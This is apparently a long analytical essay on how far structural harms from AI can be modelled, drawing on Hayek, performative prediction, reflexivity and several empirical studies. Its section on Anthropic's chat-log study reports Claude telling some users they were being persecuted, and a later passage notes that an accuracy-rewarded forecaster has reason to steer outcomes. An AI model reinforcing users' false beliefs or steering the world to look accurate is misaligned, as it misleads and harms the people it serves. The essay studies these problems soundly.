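A modeller of harm needs less knowledge than a planner. A planning board must decide how much tin each factory receives, so it needs facts about every factory. A modeller who wants to know whether a country's doctors are losing skill can test a random sample. If she tests 400 doctors each year as they work without AI, and about 80% pass, chance alone will rarely move the pass rate by more than six percentage points from one year to the next. A fall of ten points would be a clear signal, even though she knows nothing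 about the doctors she didn't test.

Hayek's point about rapid change also matters less here. A manufacturer has to respond to a tin shortage within days, but skills fade over months or years, so an annual test can arrive in time to be useful.

Hayek's point about statistics still fully applies, because the modeller has to decide what to test. He warned that social scientists often treat something as important just because they can measure it. A hospital that measures only its output makes this mistake. Choosing a better test takes local knowledge, since the people who read scans every day are most likely to know which cases a doctor must be able to handle when the system is down. Broader harms are even harder to test for. For example, there is no agreed test of how much influence people have over their culture, so it's unclear what a survey of gradual disempowerment would sample.

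Forecasts of timing and size, and detailed remedies, still depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. A modeller may establish that skill is falling without knowing how doctors would respond to compulsory unaided sessions. Some might take them seriously while others quietly checked their answers against the system. Hayek advised acting like a gardener, who provides good conditions for growth, rather than a craftsman, who shapes the result. A health ministry could follow this advice by requiring every department to keep enough doctors who can work unaided and letting each department decide how.

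### Whether AI can gather the scattered pieces

These arguments assume that local knowledge stays local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will weaken that assumption because it can turn knowledge that people used to carry in their heads into data that a central office can copy, and can process far more of that data than a human manager could.

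The argument uses a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The managers can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Who owns the equipment affects how much they gain from that effort, because ownership determines what each could earn if cooperation broke down.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds 1 when she works with headquarters and uses only her own café's equipment. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, and the same hour adds λ, which is at least 1. If the manager owns her café, she can also earn something without headquarters, and there her hour adds α, which lies between 0 and 1. The model divides the firm's surplus by averaging what each party adds over the possible orders in which the parties could join. This gives weights of 1/6 to what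 the manager adds when paired with headquarters and 1/2 to what she adds alone. A third part, for all three parties working together, doesn't depend on who owns what. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' incentives are also stronger under central ownership, so in that case central ownership is better overall. If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

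The knowledge problem reverses this result. If only the manager knows how to use her café's equipment profitably, and she can't pass that knowledge on, local ownership is better, because ownership by headquarters would weaken her incentive without strengthening headquarters' incentive. But if AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the inequality applies again.

Processing power enters in a version with N managers, in which headquarters can keep track of only K cafés. Central ownership is then better if

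λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with evidence of centralisation. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and what to bake. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. These cases show that information technology can help to centralise decisions, but most of them predate current AI. A rising market share also does not show that local knowledge has moved, and it could result from the wave of private-equity takeovers that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention.

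The weakest step is the model's assumption that knowledge will be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons to expect this, including systems that learn from recordings of experts at work. But their retail example relies on sales data, which record what customers have already bought. Such data may replace a shopkeeper's memory of who likes peppermint ice cream, but they don't show what B will do when A fails to deliver. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that people still have an advantage with rare cases, in radiology among other fields, and they expect it to shrink. They add that doubts about this go against the premise of the volume they were writing for, that AI can do all human cognitive work. Their conclusion therefore depends on a very strong assumption.

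The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical, arguing in *The AI Calculation Debate* that some outcomes will stay unpredictable for AI because it lacks adequate data. A present lack of data is weak evidence for a permanent limit, since companies now routinely collect data that nobody had forty years ago. Sunstein's claim is most secure where the data do not exist yet because the outcome depends on choices people have still to make and on how they influence one another, as in experiments on which songs become hits. The two positions are largely compatible, because AI might gather most of what people already know and still be unable to forecast what they will do next.

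If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, the process that makes better data available may itself cause structural harm. They warn that centralised economic power can turn into political power, and that people will have less reason to invest in skills. In the hospital, an AI system that learned from expert readers could also leave fewer experts for the next version to learn from. The data would belong to the firms that collected them, so an independent modeller might see no more than before.

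### What chat logs reveal

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, published a study of its own logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work outside Anthropic and helped write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

Sharma and colleagues studied "situational disempowerment", which occurs when people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated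 the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked with AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

The most common severe type was potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude emphatically told users that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users regretting that they had sent a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations,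 signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgements.

A survey of users could easily have missed some of this. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, even where the transcript suggested that they had adopted a false belief. Hayek's argument relies on the person on the spot knowing her own circumstances better than a distant observer does. Someone who is wrong about those circumstances cannot report the error, so here the distant observer may have the advantage.

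The exact rates are less certain than the decimals suggest. Over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Small errors also matter a lot for something this rare. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their figures as high-precision estimates, and they expect the rates to differ for other companies' assistants.

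Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, they used over 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot fully explain the increase. But they could not tell whether the models had changed people's behaviour, users had become more willing to confide, or different people had started to leave ratings. It is also uncertain whether the share rose in unrated conversations.

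Much of what matters for a structural harm happens outside the chat. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see whether a user talked the problem over with her sister, or regretted her decision a year later without telling Claude. They did not count every loss of skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by their definition. A loss counts only if it impairs how people perceive the world, judge it or act on their values, and a radiologist's fading skill would hardly show in one conversation. The researchers describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured.

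The logs also don't show what users would have done without Claude. A man who asked it how to end a relationship might otherwise have asked a wise friend, or sent a crueller message. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials. A trial could show how using an assistant less affects individuals, but it would show much less about a change in society as a whole, because the people who went without AI would still have colleagues, employers and newspapers that used it.

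## How people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome

Even if a modeller knew everything that people know today, publishing a forecast would give those people new information, and they might then act differently. Social scientists call this reflexivity. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) explained that forecasting human affairs differs from predicting the return of Halley's comet, because the prediction does not alter the comet's orbit.

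### Forecasts that cause or prevent what they predict

Merton imagined a bank that was solvent in 1932 but falsely rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors who believed the rumour queued to withdraw their money, the queue alarmed others, and within two days the bank had failed. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Afterwards, the people who spread the belief can cite events as proof that they were right, which Merton called a "reign of error".

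Merton's main concern was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many Black workers with little work other than strikebreaking. Strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted them, and Merton took this as evidence that the exclusion came first.

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. Traffic forecasts can work this way, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. People who warn of a harm usually hope the warning will change behaviour enough to prevent it.

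The same forecast can make a harm more likely or less likely, depending on who acts on it. If medical students hear that AI will soon read every scan, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and the shortage will push hospitals to delegate more to AI. If the head of a radiology department hears the same forecast, she may require staff to read some scans without AI, which would preserve their skill. To predict which effect will be larger, a modeller has to know who hears the forecast and what they can do in response.

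### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper also noticed that predictions can influence the events they predict. He called this the "Oedipus effect", which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists among the later names for Merton's idea. But Popper's best-known argument against predicting history, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), applies even if nobody hears the prediction. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific methods, since anyone who could fully describe a discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

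Popper's argument applies to AI, because AI's effects depend on methods that researchers have yet to invent. But it is weaker than it looks, because someone can predict that a capability will improve without knowing how. The hospital's equations require only the machine's future performance on scans as an input, not its design. Popper also accepted that social theories can be used to predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He was arguing against the belief that history as a whole follows a course that science can discover.

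### Relations that change with the policy

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists used large statistical models to compare government policies. They estimated from past data how spending, investment and wages affected one another, then simulated a new policy while holding those relations fixed. In his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas objected that the relations come from people's decisions, which depend on the policy people expect, so the relations can change when the policy does.

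One of his examples was the Phillips curve, a statistical relation that seemed to let governments buy higher employment and output with higher inflation. In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own goods at once but have to guess the general level of prices. When prices rise unexpectedly fast, each seller mistakes part of the rise for extra demand for her own goods and produces more. In the simplest case,

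output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where k is a positive constant. Suppose that people expect inflation of 2%, and that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal, and a statistician who plots many such years finds a reliable upward line. A government that trusts the line might hold inflation at 6%, hoping to keep output 2% above normal. Once sellers come to expect 6%, the gain disappears.

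Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts, which economists kept accurate by adjusting the models to recent errors, but he argued that this accuracy was no evidence that the models could evaluate policies. A model can therefore predict well and still be a poor guide to which remedies work best. Lucas thought that economists could estimate people's responses to fixed, well-understood rules, and he concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence".

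The hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose a health ministry finds that surprise tests lead doctors to practise unaided reading all year round. If it then announces that the test will always fall in June, they might practise only in May. The effect the ministry measured was real, but it depended on the tests being a surprise. Other relations should be more stable. How fast an unused skill fades depends mostly on human memory, whereas doctors change their habits at a speed that depends on what they expect from their employer. The Lucas critique therefore applies most strongly to the parts of a model that depend on expectations, and a modeller can identify those parts in advance.

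### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon made an argument similar to theirs about election forecasts the same year. All three had to deal with an apparent infinite regress, in which a forecaster corrects for people's reaction, people react to the corrected forecast, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani later described this regress in *Reflexive Prediction* as the original reason for pessimism.

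A small example shows how the regress can stop. Suppose that 80% of firms would fully automate a task if nobody published a forecast. Firms that expect most of their rivals to automate may prefer to keep their staff and sell a human service, so every ten percentage points in a published forecast put off 5% of firms. If p is the published share, the actual share is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If a forecaster announces that 80% of firms will automate, only 40% do. She can find a forecast that stays accurate after she announces it by solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p, where p is the share she announces and the right side is the share of firms that then automate. The solution is 0.8/1.5, or about 53.3%.

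Such a forecast exists for many other reactions too. The forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, so the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap between outcome and forecast must be zero for at least one forecast in that range. Continuity is a fair assumption when thousands of firms decide separately, but a poor one when a single body, such as a parliament, acts once a forecast passes a threshold.

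Continuity guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but a forecaster can calculate it only if she knows the reaction function R, including how far people will believe her, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If firms give the forecast only half the weight she assumed, the true reaction is 0.8 − 0.25p. The self-consistent forecast would then have been 0.64, and her forecast of 0.533 leads to an outcome of 0.667. Belief also changes with a forecaster's reputation, and nobody has past data on how firms respond to forecasts of a kind of automation that is only now becoming possible. A scenario of AI's future that leaves out public resistance does not avoid the problem, because it in effect assumes that the reaction is zero.

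Later work narrowed the result in some ways. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that in most cases where forecasts defeat themselves, at least one correct forecast "conceptually" exists.

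There may also be more than one correct forecast. The firms in the example do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and Palacio-Vera calls such actors "hermits". "Trackers" do the same as they expect others to do, like the depositors in a bank run or firms in a race to automate. If R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all self-consistent. If a forecaster starts at 0.6 and publishes each result as her next forecast, the share rises to 0.648 and keeps rising towards 1. If she starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.352 and keeps falling towards 0. The post *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which is about AI systems that make forecasts, notes that the starting point and the procedure determine which self-consistent forecast the system reaches. Correctness alone therefore cannot determine which forecast to publish, although a forecast of 1 leads every firm to automate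 and a forecast of 0 leads none to.

### Finding the forecast by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know R may still reach a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly publishing the latest result as her next forecast. In the first example, if she starts with 0.8, the results are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, and they approach 0.533. Each round halves the error and reverses its direction because R has a slope of −0.5.

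Now suppose that firms react more strongly, so that R(p) = 1.2 − 1.5p, kept between 0 and 1. A self-consistent forecast still exists, at 0.48, but each round now multiplies the size of the error by 1.5. A forecaster who starts close to it, at 0.5, gets 0.45, then 0.525, then about 0.41, and within ten rounds her forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine-learning models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those settings. The settings θ* are *performatively stable* if no other settings would fit the resulting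 data better:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

Here ℓ is the model's error on a data point z, and E is the average. A bank that retrained a stable model on the data that resulted from using it would get the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The number ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings. γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its lowest point, and β limits how much the slope of the error can change when the data or the settings change. The condition requires people's reaction to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. When the model is a single number and the error is squared, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope of R is between −1 and 1. A reaction of 0.5 meets this condition,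 but a reaction of 1.5 does not. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails.

Forecasts can still converge when the condition fails. A forecaster facing the stronger reaction could move only halfway from her last forecast to the last result. Starting at 0.8, she would then publish 0.4, 0.5, 0.475 and 0.481, and soon settle at 0.48. Researchers have also extended the guarantees to more cases, and *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) gives conditions for nonlinear models.

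Stable points are harder to find in models with many settings. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding one is "PPAD-hard" even slightly beyond the threshold, which means nobody knows how to do it efficiently in general. When reactions change abruptly, a stable point may not exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. This might happen if a parliament banned full automation whenever forecasters expected most firms to adopt it. No forecast comes true, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0.

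*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both obstacles by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. If a learning method's average error over time is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, a random mixture of the models it produces is approximately stable however people react, and the approximation improves with more rounds. In the parliament example, the forecaster could choose at random between forecasts just under and just over one half. Her forecasts would match the average outcome but be of little use for planning, because every firm automates in some rounds and none does in others.

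In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves a similar result for forecasts that affect outcomes but not the characteristics the forecasts are based on. A forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, meaning that events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Yet those predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose each firm automates with exactly the probability that she publishes for it. A forecast of 50% for every firm would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help predict which firms automate, even though forecasts of 0% or 100% would be right every time.

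When people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome, a forecaster can be accurate in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call them learning, which means fitting the forecast to the world as it is, and steering, which means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has a reason to steer, even towards a harmful outcome.

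The theorems also measure convergence in rounds rather than years. With a slope of −0.9, cutting the error to a tenth takes 22 rounds, and convergence slows further as the slope approaches 1 in size. A video platform can retrain its model every night, but a modeller of skill loss who has to wait five years for each result would need more than a century for 22 rounds, and doctors would not react in the same way throughout. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to reactions that depend on all the models used so far, but this does not shorten the wait. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) adds that the strength of people's reactions also determines whether a forecaster can give valid ranges of uncertainty, so she cannot rely on wider error bars to solve the problem.

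### Telling a heeded warning from a wrong one

Suppose the forecaster in the first example announces that 80% of firms will automate, and 40% do. She was right about what would have happened without her warning, and the warning halved the amount of automation. If she had announced 53.3%, exactly that share of firms would have automated. If automation is the harm, the less accurate forecast prevented more of it, so accuracy alone is a poor test of a harm model.

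But another forecaster could also announce 0.8 in an industry where only 40% of firms ever meant to automate. Her numbers would look the same, and she too could say that people heeded her warning. Unless someone asks for more evidence, any failed forecast of harm can be excused this way. Forecasts that come true also need checking, because a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, as the rumour about Merton's bank did.

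A record that separates these cases has to begin before the outcome is known. The forecaster should publish a dated estimate of what will happen if nobody responds and another for the response she expects, and specify who would have to act and how. The record should then show what those people did, when and why. If a firm cancels a project after its board discusses the warning, that is some evidence that the warning had an effect, but a project that ended because the firm ran out of money before she published should not count. The response must also be large enough to explain the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If only 5% of firms changed their plans, the warning cannot directly explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

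The best evidence of whether a forecast was right usually comes from people who did not respond to it. Suppose a ministry warns that the share of doctors who pass a test without AI will fall from 80% to 60% in five years if hospitals do nothing, and half the hospitals introduce sessions in which doctors work without AI. If the pass rate five years later is 79% in those hospitals and 61% in the rest, the warning was probably right. If it is 79% everywhere, either the warning was wrong or something else kept doctors' skills from declining.

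Hospitals that choose to act may already differ from the others, so a fixed cutoff allows a fairer comparison. Farina and Perdomo cite research on public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff were reportedly much more likely to graduate than pupils above it. Pupils just below and just above a cutoff should otherwise be very similar, so a jump in graduation rates at that point suggests that the prediction, or the help it triggered, changed the outcome.

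Society-wide harms rarely allow a comparison between people who heard a warning and people who didn't. A warning about gradual disempowerment can reach every country at once, which leaves no unwarned economy to compare against. The modeller can still predict the early steps of the process. Suppose she expects firms to stop hiring juniors before anything else happens. If they keep hiring juniors when nobody has yet responded to her warning, she can't attribute that failure to a later response. Without a record of such predictions, the author of a failed forecast has no grounds for claiming that it worked as a warning, even though it might have.

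## Experiments on how far social outcomes can be predicted

Complexity, missing knowledge and people's reactions are reasons to expect social forecasts to fail. Several research teams have tried to measure how badly these forecasts fail by asking for predictions that they could check.

### Running history eight times

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) asked why experts so rarely predict hit songs, even though hits are so much more successful than other songs. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Listeners rated each song they played and could then download it.

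The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two conditions. In one, listeners saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds". Each world had its own download counts, which started at zero and were visible only to people in that world.

Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently. Success also became harder to predict. The researchers measured unpredictability by comparing a song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. A song with 2%, 3% and 7% in three worlds would score (1 + 5 + 4)/3, or about 3.3 percentage points. The average score over all songs was higher than when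 the researchers compared random halves of the independent group in the same way. In a second experiment, the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and both inequality and unpredictability rose further.

Quality still had some effect on how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among the independent listeners, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any level of success was possible for the rest.

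In ordinary life an expert sees only one history. If she fails to predict a hit, she may have misjudged the song, or the result may have depended on who happened to arrive first, and she has no way to tell. The eight worlds had the same songs, the same starting counts and audiences that differed only by chance, so no further research into the songs or the audience could have told her which world would favour which song. The differences between worlds therefore show how much of her error is due to chance. The rest is ignorance, which better research could reduce. (Chance is relative here. Someone who knew every listener's taste and order of arrival might have predicted each world, but no record company knows that, and no health ministry knows the equivalent about doctors.)

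Sunstein's doubts about AI planners rest partly on findings like these, but the experiment also supports pattern prediction. A forecaster who said that social influence would increase inequality would have been right in all eight worlds, even without being able to name any of the winners. Salganik and colleagues also warn that the winner in any one world looks like the obvious choice afterwards, because listeners who can see one another's choices end up agreeing more. Similarly, if most hospitals end up depending on one AI supplier, its success will be easy to explain as inevitable, even if another supplier could have won.

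### Thousands of facts about each family

The Music Lab researchers knew little about their listeners as individuals. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether much richer data would make individual lives predictable. It reported on an open competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from the Fragile Families study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, its material hardship, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training.

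The organisers gave competitors the age-fifteen outcomes for half of the families and kept back the rest for scoring. This made the task easier than a true forecast, because competitors could learn from children who had already turned fifteen. The organisers scored all 160 teams by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone).

The R² score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means about 2.5% smaller.

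Salganik and colleagues also fitted a simple regression with four variables that an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than this regression, and many others were worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The teams all made large errors on the same families, usually those whose outcomes were far from average, such as families that had been evicted.

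Researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data, so the result was awkward for the field. Salganik and colleagues suggest that social scientists may understand children's lives less well than they thought, or that it is possible to understand lives through good description and causal knowledge without being able to predict them well. Another possibility is that existing theories are correct but don't explain why lives are so hard to predict. Researchers can't tell from the competition which explanation is right, because they can observe each family's life only once. Some of the error may be due to chance, and some to missing information, including the family's location, which the organisers had removed for privacy.

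### From one family to ten thousand

The competition tested predictions about individual families, but structural harms concern whole populations, and totals can be much easier to predict than individual outcomes. If each of 10,000 families independently has a 6% chance of eviction, nobody can say which families will lose their homes, but the number evicted will almost certainly be between 550 and 650, because chance variations among families largely cancel out.

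Prediction errors for individual families cancel out only if they are independent. If a shared cause such as a recession gives the families' outcomes a correlation of just 0.01, the likely range becomes about ten times as wide, and adding more families barely narrows it. In Music Lab, people's choices depended on one another, and the totals became less predictable.

So neither the poor scores for individual families nor the steadiness of many national statistics shows whether structural harms are predictable. That depends on how strongly people influence one another's choices. If each doctor decides for herself when to use the AI system, a ministry might forecast the national share of delegated scans quite well. But if doctors copy their colleagues and hospitals copy one another, which is how structural harms often spread, a few early decisions could change that share.

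### Data that nobody chose

The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge could score every entry because they had held back outcomes for a known set of families. Much of the data modellers use is collected less systematically. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) considers "passive" data, meaning whatever a social system happens to produce, such as the film ratings people choose to post.

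Machine-learning researchers normally check a model by hiding part of their data and seeing how well the model predicts it. This works if the hidden cases resemble those on which people will use the model. That assumption fails for passively collected data such as film ratings. People rate films that they chose or that a website recommended, so a few films get huge numbers of ratings and most get very few. But the website's operators want to predict how much every user would like every film.

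A small example shows why hidden ratings don't help. Suppose users differ only in how much they like action and romance, and a rating is the sum of the two tastes, each multiplied by how much of that ingredient the film has. A user gives 4 to a film with one unit of each. Her tastes for action and romance could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. For a film with one unit of romance and no action, these tastes imply ratings of 0, 2 and 4. All three predictions are consistent with the rating she gave, and testing the model on other people's ratings won't show which is right.

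With two dimensions of taste, the website needs at least two ratings from each user. With k dimensions (the table of ratings then has rank k), it needs at least k ratings for each user and each film, and these have to involve films and users that also have enough ratings. Nickel proves that if the data don't meet these conditions, and if every table of rank k or less that fits the data is equally likely, then the probability of estimating the model's overall error to within any fixed margin is zero. This applies to every method of estimation, including those that reweight the data to correct for bias.

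The condition quickly becomes demanding. With numbers chosen to match a well-known set of book ratings, the share of users for whom a valid test is possible is at most

(8/k)^2.38.

The share of users is 58.8% if k is 10, 11.3% if k is 20 and 0.2% if k is 100. Collecting more of the same data does little to fix this, because the extra ratings mostly go to items that already have plenty. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million items, seeing a randomly chosen item even once would take at least 2 × 10²¹ samples on average.

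Nickel also tried this on MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. He built 100 complete tables of rank 50 that all matched the known ratings almost exactly. On the missing ratings, two such tables typically differed by 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair.

The theorem is about checking recommendation and question-answering systems, and it doesn't prove that nobody can model a society. There are also several ways to avoid the problem it identifies. A test can still be valid for new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones, or for users who have given many ratings. Researchers can choose their cases deliberately, or collect the particular data points that are missing. They can also assume more about the world than Nickel does, since treating every table that fits the data as equally likely is already a strong assumption. Nickel replies that using the data to check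 the extra assumptions would be circular. That seems right, but modellers often have other evidence, such as experiments on how memory works.

A ministry studying structural harms can avoid the film website's problem by testing 400 randomly chosen doctors instead of relying on whichever hospitals volunteer their results. Anthropic's trend analysis of chat logs had the same problem, because it used only conversations that users had chosen to rate. Coverage can also differ between groups. For a model of rank 60, Nickel calculates that valid tests would be possible for 67% of the technicians in MovieLens but only 14% of the homemakers. A model of harm might likewise seem well tested overall but be almost untested for the people who suffer most.

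### Simulated people

Some researchers hope to simulate a society repeatedly, with language models playing the people, because a real society can't be rerun. This would be very useful if the simulated people behaved enough like real ones. Most of the evidence so far on whether they do is about individuals rather than whole societies.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on whether such simulations can count as behavioural evidence, lists several attempts to check them. In one, researchers surveyed 3,200 people with 16 different identities, then measured whether a model told to play a member of a group answered more like the group's members or more like outsiders. Another, *Not Yet: Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Respondents for Psychometric Research*, compared models with people on two standard personality questionnaires, including the averages and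 spread of the answers and whether different traits correlated in the models as they do in people.

Checking the spread matters because a simulation could match the average person perfectly and still get the group completely wrong. A standard example from sociology, adapted here to a hospital, shows how. In a department of a hundred doctors, each starts delegating once a certain number of colleagues do. If one doctor needs no colleagues, the next needs one, and so on up to 99, each doctor who starts triggers another until all of them delegate. If every doctor instead has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody starts delegating.

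*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, a 2025 critique, notes that simulations of games and economic behaviour can be checked against many human experiments, while simulations of social networks and culture often have no direct human data for comparison and rely on qualitative resemblance. Structural harms, including the loss of human agency that some agent-based models try to represent, mostly belong to the second group, so the simulations that would be most useful for studying them are also the hardest to check.

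Larooij and Törnberg's (2026) review of the field is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, and a position paper from the same year is titled *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). One check of robustness is to reword the instructions or switch to another language model and see whether the conclusion still holds. A conclusion that disappears when the instructions are reworded is not a finding about people, but even one that holds could be false, because language models learn from much the same text and may share the same mistakes.

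### AI systems as forecasters

Language models have a better record at forecasting real events. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, generates some questions from data series such as share prices and takes others from prediction platforms. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast, which combines the group's predictions on each question.

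The human side of that comparison is weak. The institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and extrapolates statistically from their answers. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares systems that keep changing with human performance at one point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Platform questions raise another difficulty, because forecasters receive the current market price. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. A system can therefore do respectably on those questions by copying the price.

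Live contests avoid the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, also combined as a team. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points per question. By early 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts it at 0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

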